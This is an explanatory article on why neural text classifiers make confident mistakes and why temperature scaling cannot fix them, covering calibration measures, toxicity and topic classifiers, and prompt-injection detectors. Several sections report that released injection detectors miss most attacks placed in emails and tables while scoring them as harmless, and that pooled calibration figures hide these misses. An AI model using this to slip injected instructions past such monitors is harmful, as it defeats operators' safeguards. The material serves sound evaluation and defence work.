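# High-confidence errors in neural text classifiers and why temperature scaling does not repair them

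## Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar text

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and schools use them to look for AI-written essays. Companies that build on language models use them to screen input for prompt injection, which is text meant to override the operator's instructions. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Along with a class, they return a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability that the class is correct. Software acts on that number, so a message with a spam score of 0.99 goes straight to the junk folder, while one with a score of 0.55 may go to a person for review.

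Neural classifiers often give wrong answers scores close to 1, especially on text unlike their training data. A high-confidence error is a wrong answer with a score of 0.9 or more, though some studies use a different threshold. The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw outputs by a single fitted number after training and changes nothing else. Whether this can correct high-confidence errors depends on how the classifier produces its scores.

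### From a sentence to a score

Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a page from the company's course on language models, shows how a small sentiment classifier processes the sentence "I hate this so much!" The classifier is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe in *BERT*. BERT is an encoder, which means it reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task, in this case sentences from film reviews marked positive or negative.

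A tokenizer cuts the sentence into six tokens (five words and the exclamation mark), adds a marker at each end, and replaces each of the eight with an integer. "Hate" becomes 5223. The network then computes a vector of 768 numbers for each position. In the design of Devlin and colleagues, the vector at the opening marker, called the feature vector, represents the whole text. The last layer, called the head, combines the feature vector's entries into one raw number per class, called a logit. The sentence's logits are 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive.

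The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

p(negative) = e^4.1692 / (e^4.1692 + e^−3.3464) = 64.66 / (64.66 + 0.035) = 0.9995

The larger of the two probabilities, 0.9995, is the classifier's confidence. With two classes, confidence equals 1 / (1 + e^−margin), where the margin is the winning logit minus the other logit, here 7.52. Adding 100 to both logits would therefore leave the confidence unchanged. A margin of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.9, a margin of 4.6 gives 0.99, and 6.9 gives 0.999. The course's other example sentence, whose writer claims to have waited their whole life for a Hugging Face course, has a margin of 3.17 and is classified as positive with a confidence of 0.96.

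In BERT, each logit is a weighted sum of the feature vector's entries, so the margin between two logits measures how far the text lies in the direction along which the head separates the classes. The calculation doesn't include a check on whether the text resembles the training data. Softmax also divides all the probability among the available classes, so a binary sentiment classifier will label even a parking fine positive or negative, with a confidence of at least 0.5.

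### Calibration

Softmax makes a classifier's outputs add up to one, but it does not guarantee that predictions with confidence 0.9995 are right 9,995 times in 10,000. A classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy in this way is called calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for all p between 0 and 1.

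Brom and Weigang (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and implies nothing about any single one. One wrong answer at 0.97 confidence is not evidence of bad calibration, because a perfectly calibrated classifier gets three answers in a hundred wrong at that level. High-confidence errors become a calibration problem when they are much more frequent than the scores imply.

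The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here are ten invented predictions in bins of width 0.1, leaving out the empty bins:

| Bin | Confidences | Right | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
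|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 (wrong), 0.96, 0.95 | 4 of 5 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.78, 0.74, 0.73 (wrong) | 2 of 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.58, 0.52 (wrong) | 1 of 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

ECE = (5/10 × 0.17) + (3/10 × 0.083) + (2/10 × 0.05) = 0.12

In practice, ten predictions are far too few to estimate ECE reliably. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and Brom and Weigang note that it comes out too high when the bins hold few items. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes another weakness, which is that a classifier can push ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The classifier in the table is right seven times out of ten, so if it gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.70, ECE would fall to exactly 0, but the scores would no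 longer distinguish one answer from another.

ECE can also hide rare failures. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on 980 of 1,000 messages. The other 20 are unfamiliar, and it gets every one wrong with a confidence of 0.97. Its ECE is about 0.02, which most people would consider good.

Two other measures score each prediction directly.

- The Brier score, for two classes, is the average squared difference between the probability given to a class and the outcome, 1 if the text belongs to the class and 0 if it does not.
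- Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct class.

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scores, meaning that on average they are lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. They differ in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a probability of 0.99 to an event that does not happen. Its Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, while its log loss is 4.6, on a scale with no maximum.

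### Ranking

A score can also be judged by the order in which it puts things. Take four messages, two of them attacks, and two imaginary detectors that each return a probability of "attack":

| Message | True class | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | attack | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 3 | harmless | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Detector A is badly calibrated. Its average score is 0.96, but only half of the messages are attacks, and both harmless messages are high-confidence errors. It still ranks the messages perfectly, because every attack scores higher than every harmless message. Detector B gives all four messages a score of 0.50. It is perfectly calibrated on them, since half are attacks, but its scores do not distinguish attacks from harmless messages.

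AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a random attack (the positive class here) scores higher than a random harmless input, with ties counting half. Detector A gets 1.0 and detector B gets 0.5, the value for guessing. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags at a given threshold. For detector A it is 100% at a threshold of 0.5 and zero at 0.96. Changing the threshold can therefore remove all of detector A's errors, but no threshold helps detector B tell attacks from harmless inputs.

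Researchers also compute AUROC with right and wrong answers in place of positives and negatives, which gives the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. For the ten predictions in the earlier table it is 0.71, and the wrong answer at 0.97 accounts for most of the shortfall from 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, because a model can inflate all its confidences equally and keep the same AUROC. The same property makes AUROC useful for studying high-confidence errors, because it shows whether the wrong answers would still be among the most confident ones after the scale was corrected.

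### Kinds of unfamiliar text

"Out-of-distribution" is a loose term for text that differs from the training data, and the kind of difference matters. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into background features, which have the same distribution in every class, and semantic features, whose distribution differs between classes. In a film review, the genre is a background feature and words of praise are semantic features.

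Text from a known class can have a new topic or style. If a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews, "beautifully" still signals praise, but "book" has replaced "movie". The correct label is still available, and the classifier may well choose it. Unfamiliar text is not always difficult to classify. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on sentences from film reviews, and it scored 93.8% on such sentences and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. But on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the sentence pairs came from a different collection.

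Other inputs belong to no class, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a system that books flights. The only good response is to abstain and pass the input to a person or another system. Low confidence helps to identify such inputs to some extent. When a classifier was trained on the five most common categories of a news collection, using low confidence to detect stories from the 36 other categories gave an AUROC of 0.79. The same method barely separated Yelp reviews from film reviews (0.58), but in that test the classifier was usually right, so low confidence was rarely warranted.

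Hard-benign text is harmless text that shares vocabulary or form with the harmful class. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) assembled 1,472 such examples for testing prompt-injection detectors, including security documentation and explanations of vulnerabilities. They drew 872 from public collections and wrote the other 600. Every example is labeled harmless, and an accurate count of false positives depends on those labels being correct, so they audited a sample of 200. The first author confirmed 197 as benign, and a second annotator, who could not see the first author's labels, agreed with them on 199 of the 200. In Arora and colleagues' terms, hard-benign text has semantic features of the wrong class. In their tests on comparable challenge datasets, confidence was not a useful warning sign when misleading semantic features had made the classifier overconfident.

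A classifier can fail to choose the correct label for a book review or a security manual. The request for meal vouchers has no correct label, so a classifier that answers it confidently has failed to abstain. An error rate that combines these two kinds of failure is hard to interpret.

### The classifiers in use in 2026

Fine-tuned encoders are the oldest design still in wide use. Their classes are fixed in the weights, so adding a class requires retraining. They remain competitive on narrow tasks. In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026), an encoder with 300 million parameters reached 61.9% accuracy on an eleven-class problem, compared with 61.3% for GPT-5.4 given label definitions and one example per class.

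A general language model can also serve as a classifier if the prompt lists the labels. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, describe the ways to get its answer. The operator can score each label as a continuation of the prompt, or score only the first token at which the labels differ, and then apply softmax to the scores. Alternatively, the model can write a reply that a program matches to a label, which gives a decision but no probability distribution. Some operators ask the model to state its confidence in words, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that stated confidence and token probability can disagree, with one well calibrated and the other not. The usual fault is overconfidence, and *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports that among answers with confidence above 0.9,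 substantially fewer than 90% may be correct.

TypeSafe released the first typed decision model, Jev, on 15 September 2026 (Tang and Zheng, 2026, *Typed Decision Models*). The caller sends an input, a question and a list of options with descriptions, and the model returns a probability for each option without writing any text. OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare now sell or publish models of the same kind. The open versions compute one score per option and apply softmax, so the concepts of logits and margins apply to them too. Like other classifiers with a closed list of labels, these models always choose one of the supplied options, for any input and any weights (*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, 2026). If the caller hasn't listed "none of these", a text that fits none of the options is still assigned one.

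Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and Brom and Weigang found that about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option, which hides any differences in margin among those answers. Jev's "confidence" field is rescaled, so a probability of 0.90 between two options appears there as 0.80. Vendors also make different claims about their probabilities. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) quotes TypeSafe's documentation, which says a higher probability "should correspond to a greater chance that the answer is correct", a claim about ranking. Another vendor, Liquid AI, makes the stronger claim of "calibrated probabilities". The same paper mentions a finding that Jev's probabilities on yes/no questions rank well but are poorly placed relative to the 0.5 threshold, a milder form of detector A's problem.

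None of the three designs has displaced the others. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the methods of 24 published papers with Jev on the papers' own prediction tasks. Without any training labels, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original had learned from the paper's labelled data. With 500 training labels on a smaller group of tasks, calibrating Jev and rewording its questions closed a median 72% of the gap to the published method, fine-tuned encoders closed 59%, and a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter language model closed 97%.

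### Scale or learning

Suppose a detector flags a harmless security manual at 0.99. The fault may be in the scale of the score. In that case the detector, like detector A, has learned a usable difference between manuals and attacks, and real attacks have larger margins than the manual, but all the margins are too big. Correcting the scale or raising the threshold would fix the problem. The fault may instead be in what the model has learned. In that case the manual's feature vector lies among those of the attacks and its margin is as large as theirs, so no rule that uses only the score can separate them.

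Moving the decision threshold is one way to test whether high-confidence errors come from the scale of the score or from what the model has learned. Shire and Kim moved it across the whole range from 0 to 1, for five training runs of each detector they trained. They looked for a threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct) and a false-positive rate of at most 0.10 on the hard-benign text from public collections. No threshold in any run gave both. They call this pattern "consistent with a learned-feature account rather than a calibration artifact", but they offer this as an interpretation and don't claim to have established the mechanism, so the question remains open.

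## How confident classifiers are when they are wrong

### False alarms on hard-benign text

Shire and Kim trained three prompt-injection detectors for PIDS-Bench on the same 27,093 texts, 53% of which are injections. Two are fine-tuned encoders, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa-v3, and the third is a baseline that uses logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs. About half of the injections in the whole corpus come from three public collections, and the rest are machine-made variants. Most of the harmless texts are GPT-4o-mini rewordings of prompts from four public collections of chatbot instructions. Two fine-tuning runs on the same data can produce noticeably different detectors, so Shire and Kim trained each detector five times with different random seeds. The table gives averages over the five runs, at a threshold of 0.5.

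| Detector | F1, familiar text | Harmless text flagged, familiar | Hard-benign flagged, public sources | Hard-benign flagged, written for the test | Hard-benign flagged, all 1,472 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46% | 33% | 41% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46% | 48% | 47% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31% | 48% | 38% |

DeBERTa flags about one in eighty familiar harmless texts, but more than one in three texts in the hard-benign set. The logistic regression does about as badly on that set, so over-flagging is not limited to neural networks.

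Shire and Kim report the distribution of scores on the hard-benign set for one of the five DeBERTa runs, and few of that run's false alarms were near misses with scores around 0.55 or 0.6. The detector gave 62.8% of the texts an attack score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more, leaving 5.1% in between. Even if all of that 5.1% scored above 0.5, at least 86% of the run's false alarms would be high-confidence errors.

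An attack score of 0.1 or less is also a confident answer, because it means "harmless" with a confidence of at least 0.9. Counting both high and low scores, the run gave about 95% of the texts a confidence of 0.9 or more, and 34% of those answers were wrong. A calibrated classifier would get at most 10% of such answers wrong on mixed traffic. This comparison is slightly biased against DeBERTa, because the hard-benign set contains no attacks, and attacks caught with high confidence would lower the 34%. Shire and Kim also chose these texts to be difficult, and they warn that the rates do not predict how often a detector would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

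Bad labels can't account for much of the 38% false-positive rate. In their label audit, Shire and Kim estimated a label error rate of 0.5%, with an upper confidence limit of 2.8%. The two annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

They also ran four detectors that other groups had released, at their default settings. The two specialized prompt-injection detectors flagged 22% and 80% of the hard-benign set. The two broader safety classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, flagged only 15% and 18% of it, but caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks in the ordinary test set.

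### Missed attacks

A detector can also be confidently wrong by giving an attack a score close to 0. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, looked for such errors in three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2, which is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of 399 harmless prompts from a standard collection would raise an alarm, then kept it fixed for tests on other kinds of text.

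Biswas's main result is that the detectors' average confidence on the attacks they missed was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure. Most of this follows from the low thresholds, which were 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.021 for the smaller one. A detector misses an attack when it scores the attack below the threshold, so its confidence that a missed attack is harmless must be at least one minus the threshold. That minimum is 0.972 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.996 for the larger Prompt Guard. Any detector with thresholds this low would produce a similar result, whether it was good or bad.

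The same paper contains a more useful measure, the average distance between an attack's score and 1, the score it should get. This measure covers every attack, caught or missed, and does not depend on the threshold. The table lists this attack-only error first and then the pooled ECE, which is the ordinary ECE over attacks and harmless texts together. "Documents A" and "Documents B" are two sets of attacks placed in emails and tables, tested against the same 778 harmless documents.

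| Detector | Threshold-setting collection (263 attacks) | Documents A (60 attacks) | Documents B (150 attacks) | Jailbreak prompts (396 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.588 / 0.238 | 0.759 / 0.188 | 0.850 / 0.239 | 0.169 / 0.087 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.766 / 0.302 | 0.907 / 0.062 | 0.997 / 0.159 | 0.059 / 0.028 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.927 / 0.366 | 0.982 / 0.066 | 0.995 / 0.159 | 0.364 / 0.159 |

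The detectors do well on the jailbreak prompts, which Biswas describes as close to what they were built to catch. On the other collections, the attack-only error is between 0.59 and 0.997, and it is high even on the collection used to set the thresholds.

A perfectly calibrated detector can have a high attack-only error, even though Biswas calls this number a calibration error. Documents A contains 838 texts, of which 60 are attacks. A detector that gave every text a score of 0.07 could not tell attacks from other texts, but it would be calibrated and would have an attack-only error of 0.93.

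The average score of an attack is 1 minus the error. For the larger Prompt Guard on Documents B, that average is 0.003, so at most about 3% of the attacks can have scored above 0.1. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the detector would therefore pass nearly all 150 attacks as harmless with a confidence above 0.9. This result is more reliable than one that depends on a chosen threshold.

The low thresholds also complicate the comparison between the two sizes of Prompt Guard. At its frozen threshold, the smaller model misses more attacks than the larger one, with miss rates of 84% against 53% on the threshold-setting collection, 90% against 22% on Documents A, and 97% against 69% on Documents B. Average confidence on the misses is nearly the same for both models, and Biswas concludes that size changes how often a detector misses but not how confident it is when it does. But with thresholds of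 0.004 and 0.021, that average could hardly differ between the models. The attack-only error could differ, and it is higher for the smaller model on three of the four sets. On Documents B, both models are close to the maximum.

A detector can give attacks low scores and still have learned to distinguish them from harmless documents. On Documents A, the larger Prompt Guard has an AUROC of 0.89, so attacks usually outscore harmless documents even though most scores are tiny. Its threshold of 0.004 catches 78% of these attacks but also flags 15% of the harmless documents. The low scores on this set are largely a problem of scale. On Documents B, its AUROC is only 0.63, and ProtectAI-v2's is 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

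Biswas also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by asking it whether each text contained an injection and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. On Documents B its attack-only error was 0.99, almost the same as the larger Prompt Guard's, but its AUROC was 0.91. Two detectors can therefore give attacks equally low scores even if one usually ranks attacks above harmless texts and the other barely separates them.

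### Why a good average can hide these errors

Suppose a detector reads 9,950 harmless texts and 50 attacks, and gives each an attack score of 0.01. All the scores fall in the same bin, where the average score is 0.01 and the share of attacks is 0.005, so the ECE is 0.005, an excellent result. Yet the detector has missed every attack with a confidence of 0.99. The ECE reflects only the slight overestimate in the scores. Perfect recalibration would remove it by lowering every score to 0.005, but the detector would then miss the same 50 attacks with a confidence of 0.995.

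Biswas proves a general version of this. Take *m* attacks with scores near 0 among *N* texts.

- In a bin that holds *n* texts, the presence of one attack changes the share of attacks by 1/*n*.
- The bin's weight in the ECE is *n*/*N*, so that one attack can add at most 1/*n* × *n*/*N* = 1/*N*.
- All *m* attacks together can add at most *m*/*N*.

In the example, the limit is 50/10,000, or 0.005. With ten times as much traffic and the same 50 attacks, it would be 0.0005. A missed attack counts less when attacks are rarer, and they are rare in most deployments.

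On Documents A, the larger Prompt Guard has a pooled ECE of 0.062, which many auditors would accept, but its attack-only error on the same scores is 0.907. We learn very little about the detector from the pooled figure. A program that returned 0 for every text would get 0.072 on this set, because 7.2% of the texts are attacks. On Documents B the same program would get 0.162, and both versions of Prompt Guard get 0.159.

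Pooling results across benchmarks can also hide calibration errors, because overconfidence on one benchmark can cancel underconfidence on another. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the decision model Jev on benchmarks for failures of language models, such as flattering the user or making claims that a source does not support. On the 31 benchmarks that suited a generic yes/no question, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 when the results were pooled, but the median ECE for individual benchmarks was 0.168.

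Small samples raise ECE and explain part of that increase, but a perfectly calibrated model would have had a median ECE of only 0.074 on the same benchmarks. Jev's average probability differed from the true share of failures by a median of 0.125. It was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors largely cancel out when the benchmarks are pooled. Someone who uses Jev for a single task gets the error for that task, which the pooled figure doesn't show.

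### Toxic comments

Toxicity classifiers have a problem similar to that of security detectors, even without opponents who want them to fail. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments on news sites. On 20,000 further comments, the model misclassified 5.35% and had an ECE of 0.013.

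Most of those comments mention no social group, and the ECE on them was 0.010. On comments that mention one of eight groups, it ranged from 0.039 for women to 0.144 for Jewish people. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because Surana used 15 bins and the groups have only 83 to 566 comments each, few enough to inflate ECE. The confidence intervals show signs of this, since most of each interval lies above the estimate. For comments that mention white people, for example, ECE is 0.077 higher than for comments that mention no group, with an interval from 0.064 to 0.144.

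Error rates do not have that bias, and they also differ a lot between groups. At a threshold of 0.5, the error rate was about 20 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no group. The difference was 17 points for comments that mention black people and 4 points for comments that mention women.

Surana then tested abstention by keeping only the 70% of answers in which the classifier was most confident. The overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%, so confidence was a good guide to correctness for most comments. The gap for women disappeared, but the gap for white people shrank only from 20 points to 11, so many of the errors in that group were among the classifier's more confident answers. Hardly any of these can be false alarms above 0.9, because only 0.5% of the harmless comments that mention white people (about one comment) scored that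 high. The others must be toxic comments that the classifier passed as harmless, or false alarms with lower scores.

All of this text comes from the same source as the training data. When Surana tested the classifier on social media posts from another collection, its AUROC for toxicity fell from 0.940 to 0.564, not much better than guessing.

### Topics, empathy and hate speech

Jev's high-confidence answers are usually right on some tasks and often wrong on others. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested Jev on 7,977 items from 18 text-labeling tasks used by social scientists. Among answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more, 97.5% were right on figurative language, 92.2% on features of Indian English dialect, and only 61.1% on predicting toxicity in conversations, a task with two possible answers.

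The worst task was judging empathy in peer-support conversations. Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of 0.9 or more and got 38.3% of those right. Its accuracy on all the empathy items was 37.1%, so its confident answers were hardly more accurate than its answers overall. A user who trusted Jev on empathy after checking it on figurative language would have been wrong most of the time.

Ibrahim and Zaki ran 19 general language models on the same tasks and asked each to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The table shows Jev and five of those models. Each figure is the median over the 15 tasks in the study's main comparison.

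| Model | Share of answers with confidence 0.9 or more | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26% | 86% |
| Jev | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen 235B | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 64% |

The models that most often rate their answers as high-confidence are also the least accurate on those answers. Claude Fable 5.1 gives that rating to about one answer in five, and nearly all of those answers are correct, so stated confidence can be trustworthy even on tasks this contested.

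The same overconfidence appears in topic classification, which seems easier. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, computed confidence from the probabilities that five open language models assigned to the labels. On AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, the models' accuracy ranged from 78% to 86% and their ECE from 0.086 to 0.211. Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 85.6% and an ECE of 0.132. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.99, even though it misclassified about one story in seven.

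On AG News, Qwen3-4B's confidence was still higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% of the time, and across the five models the figure ranged from 68% to 81%. Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on labelled examples from AG News and six other tasks. Its average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. The test questions resembled the training examples, so these gains show what labelled data can do for tasks known in advance, but not how the model would behave on new ones.

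Confidence predicted errors even better in some tests of hate speech detection. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four commercial language models to classify the 3,728 test sentences of HateCheck and state their confidence. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 0.95. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by their confidence was 0.925 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.904 for DeepSeek Flash. A person who reviewed either model's least confident answers would quickly find most of its mistakes.

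For a third model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the AUROC was 0.778, and 84% of its mistakes had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Since the model was right about 95% of the time, these high-confidence mistakes made up only roughly 4 in 100 answers, and a calibrated model with an average confidence of 0.96 would make just as many mistakes. But a reviewer who checked only answers with a confidence below 0.9 would find just 16% of the model's mistakes.

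In Jev's results on the language-model failures, median accuracy rose from 0.793 to 0.933 when Guo, Deng and colleagues kept only the more confident half of its decisions on each benchmark. Confidence therefore usually helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. But a classifier's confidence can be useful on most of its input and very misleading on one group of comments or one task, and the scores don't show where it is misleading.

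### When annotators disagree

All these measurements assume that each text has one correct label. But reasonable people may label a sarcastic comment or a mildly supportive message differently, and researchers usually treat the majority's choice as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can make a perfect classifier look badly calibrated.

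Suppose that 60 out of 100 annotators think one sentence follows from another, 30 think it neither follows nor conflicts, and 10 see a contradiction. A classifier that reproduced these proportions would give the three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its top answer would count as right because it matches the majority. If it did this for every pair of sentences, its accuracy would be 100%. Its average confidence would be much lower because people disagree, and expected calibration error (ECE) counts that difference as an error.

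Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a collection of pairs chosen because the original five annotators were split on them, with each pair then judged by 100 people. A classifier that returned the human proportions had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, which was right 74% of the time, had an ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human proportions on each pair fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scaling reduced the number of pairs with very large errors, but also the number on which RoBERTa matched the human proportions almost exactly.

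In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) fitted the temperature twice for three models of the BERT family, once to majority labels and once to the proportions of people who chose each label. The temperature fitted to the human proportions was roughly 2.2 to 3.5 times as high. Higher temperatures lower a classifier's confidence, so a classifier calibrated on majority labels still made much more confident predictions than the human proportions supported. Using majority labels raised the Brier score, measured against the human proportions, by an average of 0.079. In the same experiment with photographs, where people rarely disagree, the increase was 0.003. The language models were weak, though, with accuracy of only 50% to 53% in four of the six language tests.

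Disagreement among annotators affects what should count as a high-confidence error. If a classifier gives 0.95 to one class and the annotators split 55 to 45, the score is too high whichever class had the majority. The usual evaluation counts the prediction as a success if the majority chose that class and as a high-confidence error if they didn't. Ibrahim and Zaki note that they checked Jev against a single label per item, on questions where trained annotators disagree, so some of its confident mistakes about empathy may reflect this disagreement.

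A classifier's definition of a category can also differ from the benchmark's. In the HateCheck test, all four models misclassified the same 26 sentences. Wang and Song found that 24 of these were abuse of individuals or attacks on targets that are not protected groups. The models classified them as hate speech, but they fall outside the benchmark's definition.

Sometimes the label is doubtful. Guo, Deng and colleagues examined cases where Jev confidently contradicted a benchmark, and found faulty labels in three benchmarks. In four others, the label depended on information that Jev had not received. They also had human judgements for one collection of answers to harmful requests. Jev and the automatic scorer disagreed on 116 of those answers, and the human judges agreed with Jev on 49% of the 116.

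## What temperature scaling changes and what it cannot

Temperature scaling can make a classifier less confident but cannot change its answers. Much of its effect on high-confidence errors follows from the formula, so some published results about it would hold for any classifier. The rest depends on how confident the classifier is in its errors compared with its correct answers, which only experiments can show.

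### The formula and how to fit it

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. If z_k is the logit of class k, the new probability is

p(k) = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + e^(z_2/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

With two classes, confidence becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−margin/T)). A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Temperatures above 1 shrink the margin and move the two probabilities closer together, while temperatures below 1 move them towards 0 and 1.

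Guo and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2017, as a one-parameter version of Platt scaling, an older correction. In their tests on images and documents, it was often the most effective calibration method. To fit the temperature T, a developer freezes the network, runs it on held-out labelled texts and picks the value with the lowest average log loss. Guo and colleagues assume that these texts come from the same distribution as later input, which is not true when the later input is unfamiliar.

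With two classes, we can work out what the fitted temperature achieves. Let *right* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The slope of the log loss, as 1/T varies, is the average of margin × (confidence − right). At the minimum the slope is zero, so over the held-out texts

sum of (margin × confidence) = sum of (margin × right)

The fitted temperature T makes average confidence match accuracy on the held-out texts, with larger-margin texts counting more. If every held-out text has a margin of 7 and the classifier gets 97% of them right, the fitted T is 2.01, which gives each text a confidence of 0.97. T would shrink towards 0 if the classifier made no mistakes on the held-out texts, and would grow without limit if its margin-weighted accuracy were below one half, pushing every confidence towards 0.5.

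### What stays the same

Suppose class *a* has a larger logit than class *b*. Dividing both logits by a positive temperature T keeps them in the same order, and so does raising *e* to each result. The softmax then divides both values by the same sum, so *a* is still more probable than *b*. The class with the largest logit therefore has the highest probability at every temperature, so the classifier makes the same predictions, including the same errors.

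With two classes, temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of inputs by attack score. Let *d* be a text's attack logit minus its harmless logit. Its attack score, 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), rises with *d* at any temperature. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it cannot change. Confidence likewise rises with the absolute value of *d* at any temperature, so a reviewer who starts with the least confident answers will see the same texts first.

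With three or more classes, the order of inputs by confidence can change, because confidence then depends on the gaps to all the other classes. Here are two invented texts:

| Text | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 | 0.691 |
| B | 8, 6, 0 | 0.881 | 0.721 |

Text A has two rival classes at a medium distance, and text B has one close rival and one distant one. At T = 1, the close rival makes B the less confident answer. A higher temperature gives more weight to the medium-distance rivals, so A's confidence falls below B's. Temperature scaling can therefore slightly change which answers a topic classifier sends for review, which can make the selection better or worse.

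### How far a confident error moves

The table shows confidence for three margins. The middle temperature, 2.02, is the one Shire and Kim fitted for their DeBERTa detector.

| Margin | T = 1 | T = 2.02 | T = 17.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.748 | 0.532 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.922 | 0.572 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.970 | 0.600 |

At T = 2.02, the confidence of a wrong answer with a margin of 7 falls from 0.999 to 0.970, so the answer is still a high-confidence error. Lowering its confidence to 0.6 takes a temperature of about 17, which also lowers the confidence of a correct answer with a margin of 5 from 0.993 to 0.57 and leaves hardly any answers with high confidence.

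Temperature scaling removes some errors from the high-confidence group. At T = 2.02, an answer needs a margin of at least 4.44, equivalent to an original confidence of 0.988, to keep a confidence of at least 0.9. Errors that started between 0.9 and 0.988 drop out of the group, along with all the correct answers in that range, while errors that started above 0.988 stay.

### Other post-hoc methods

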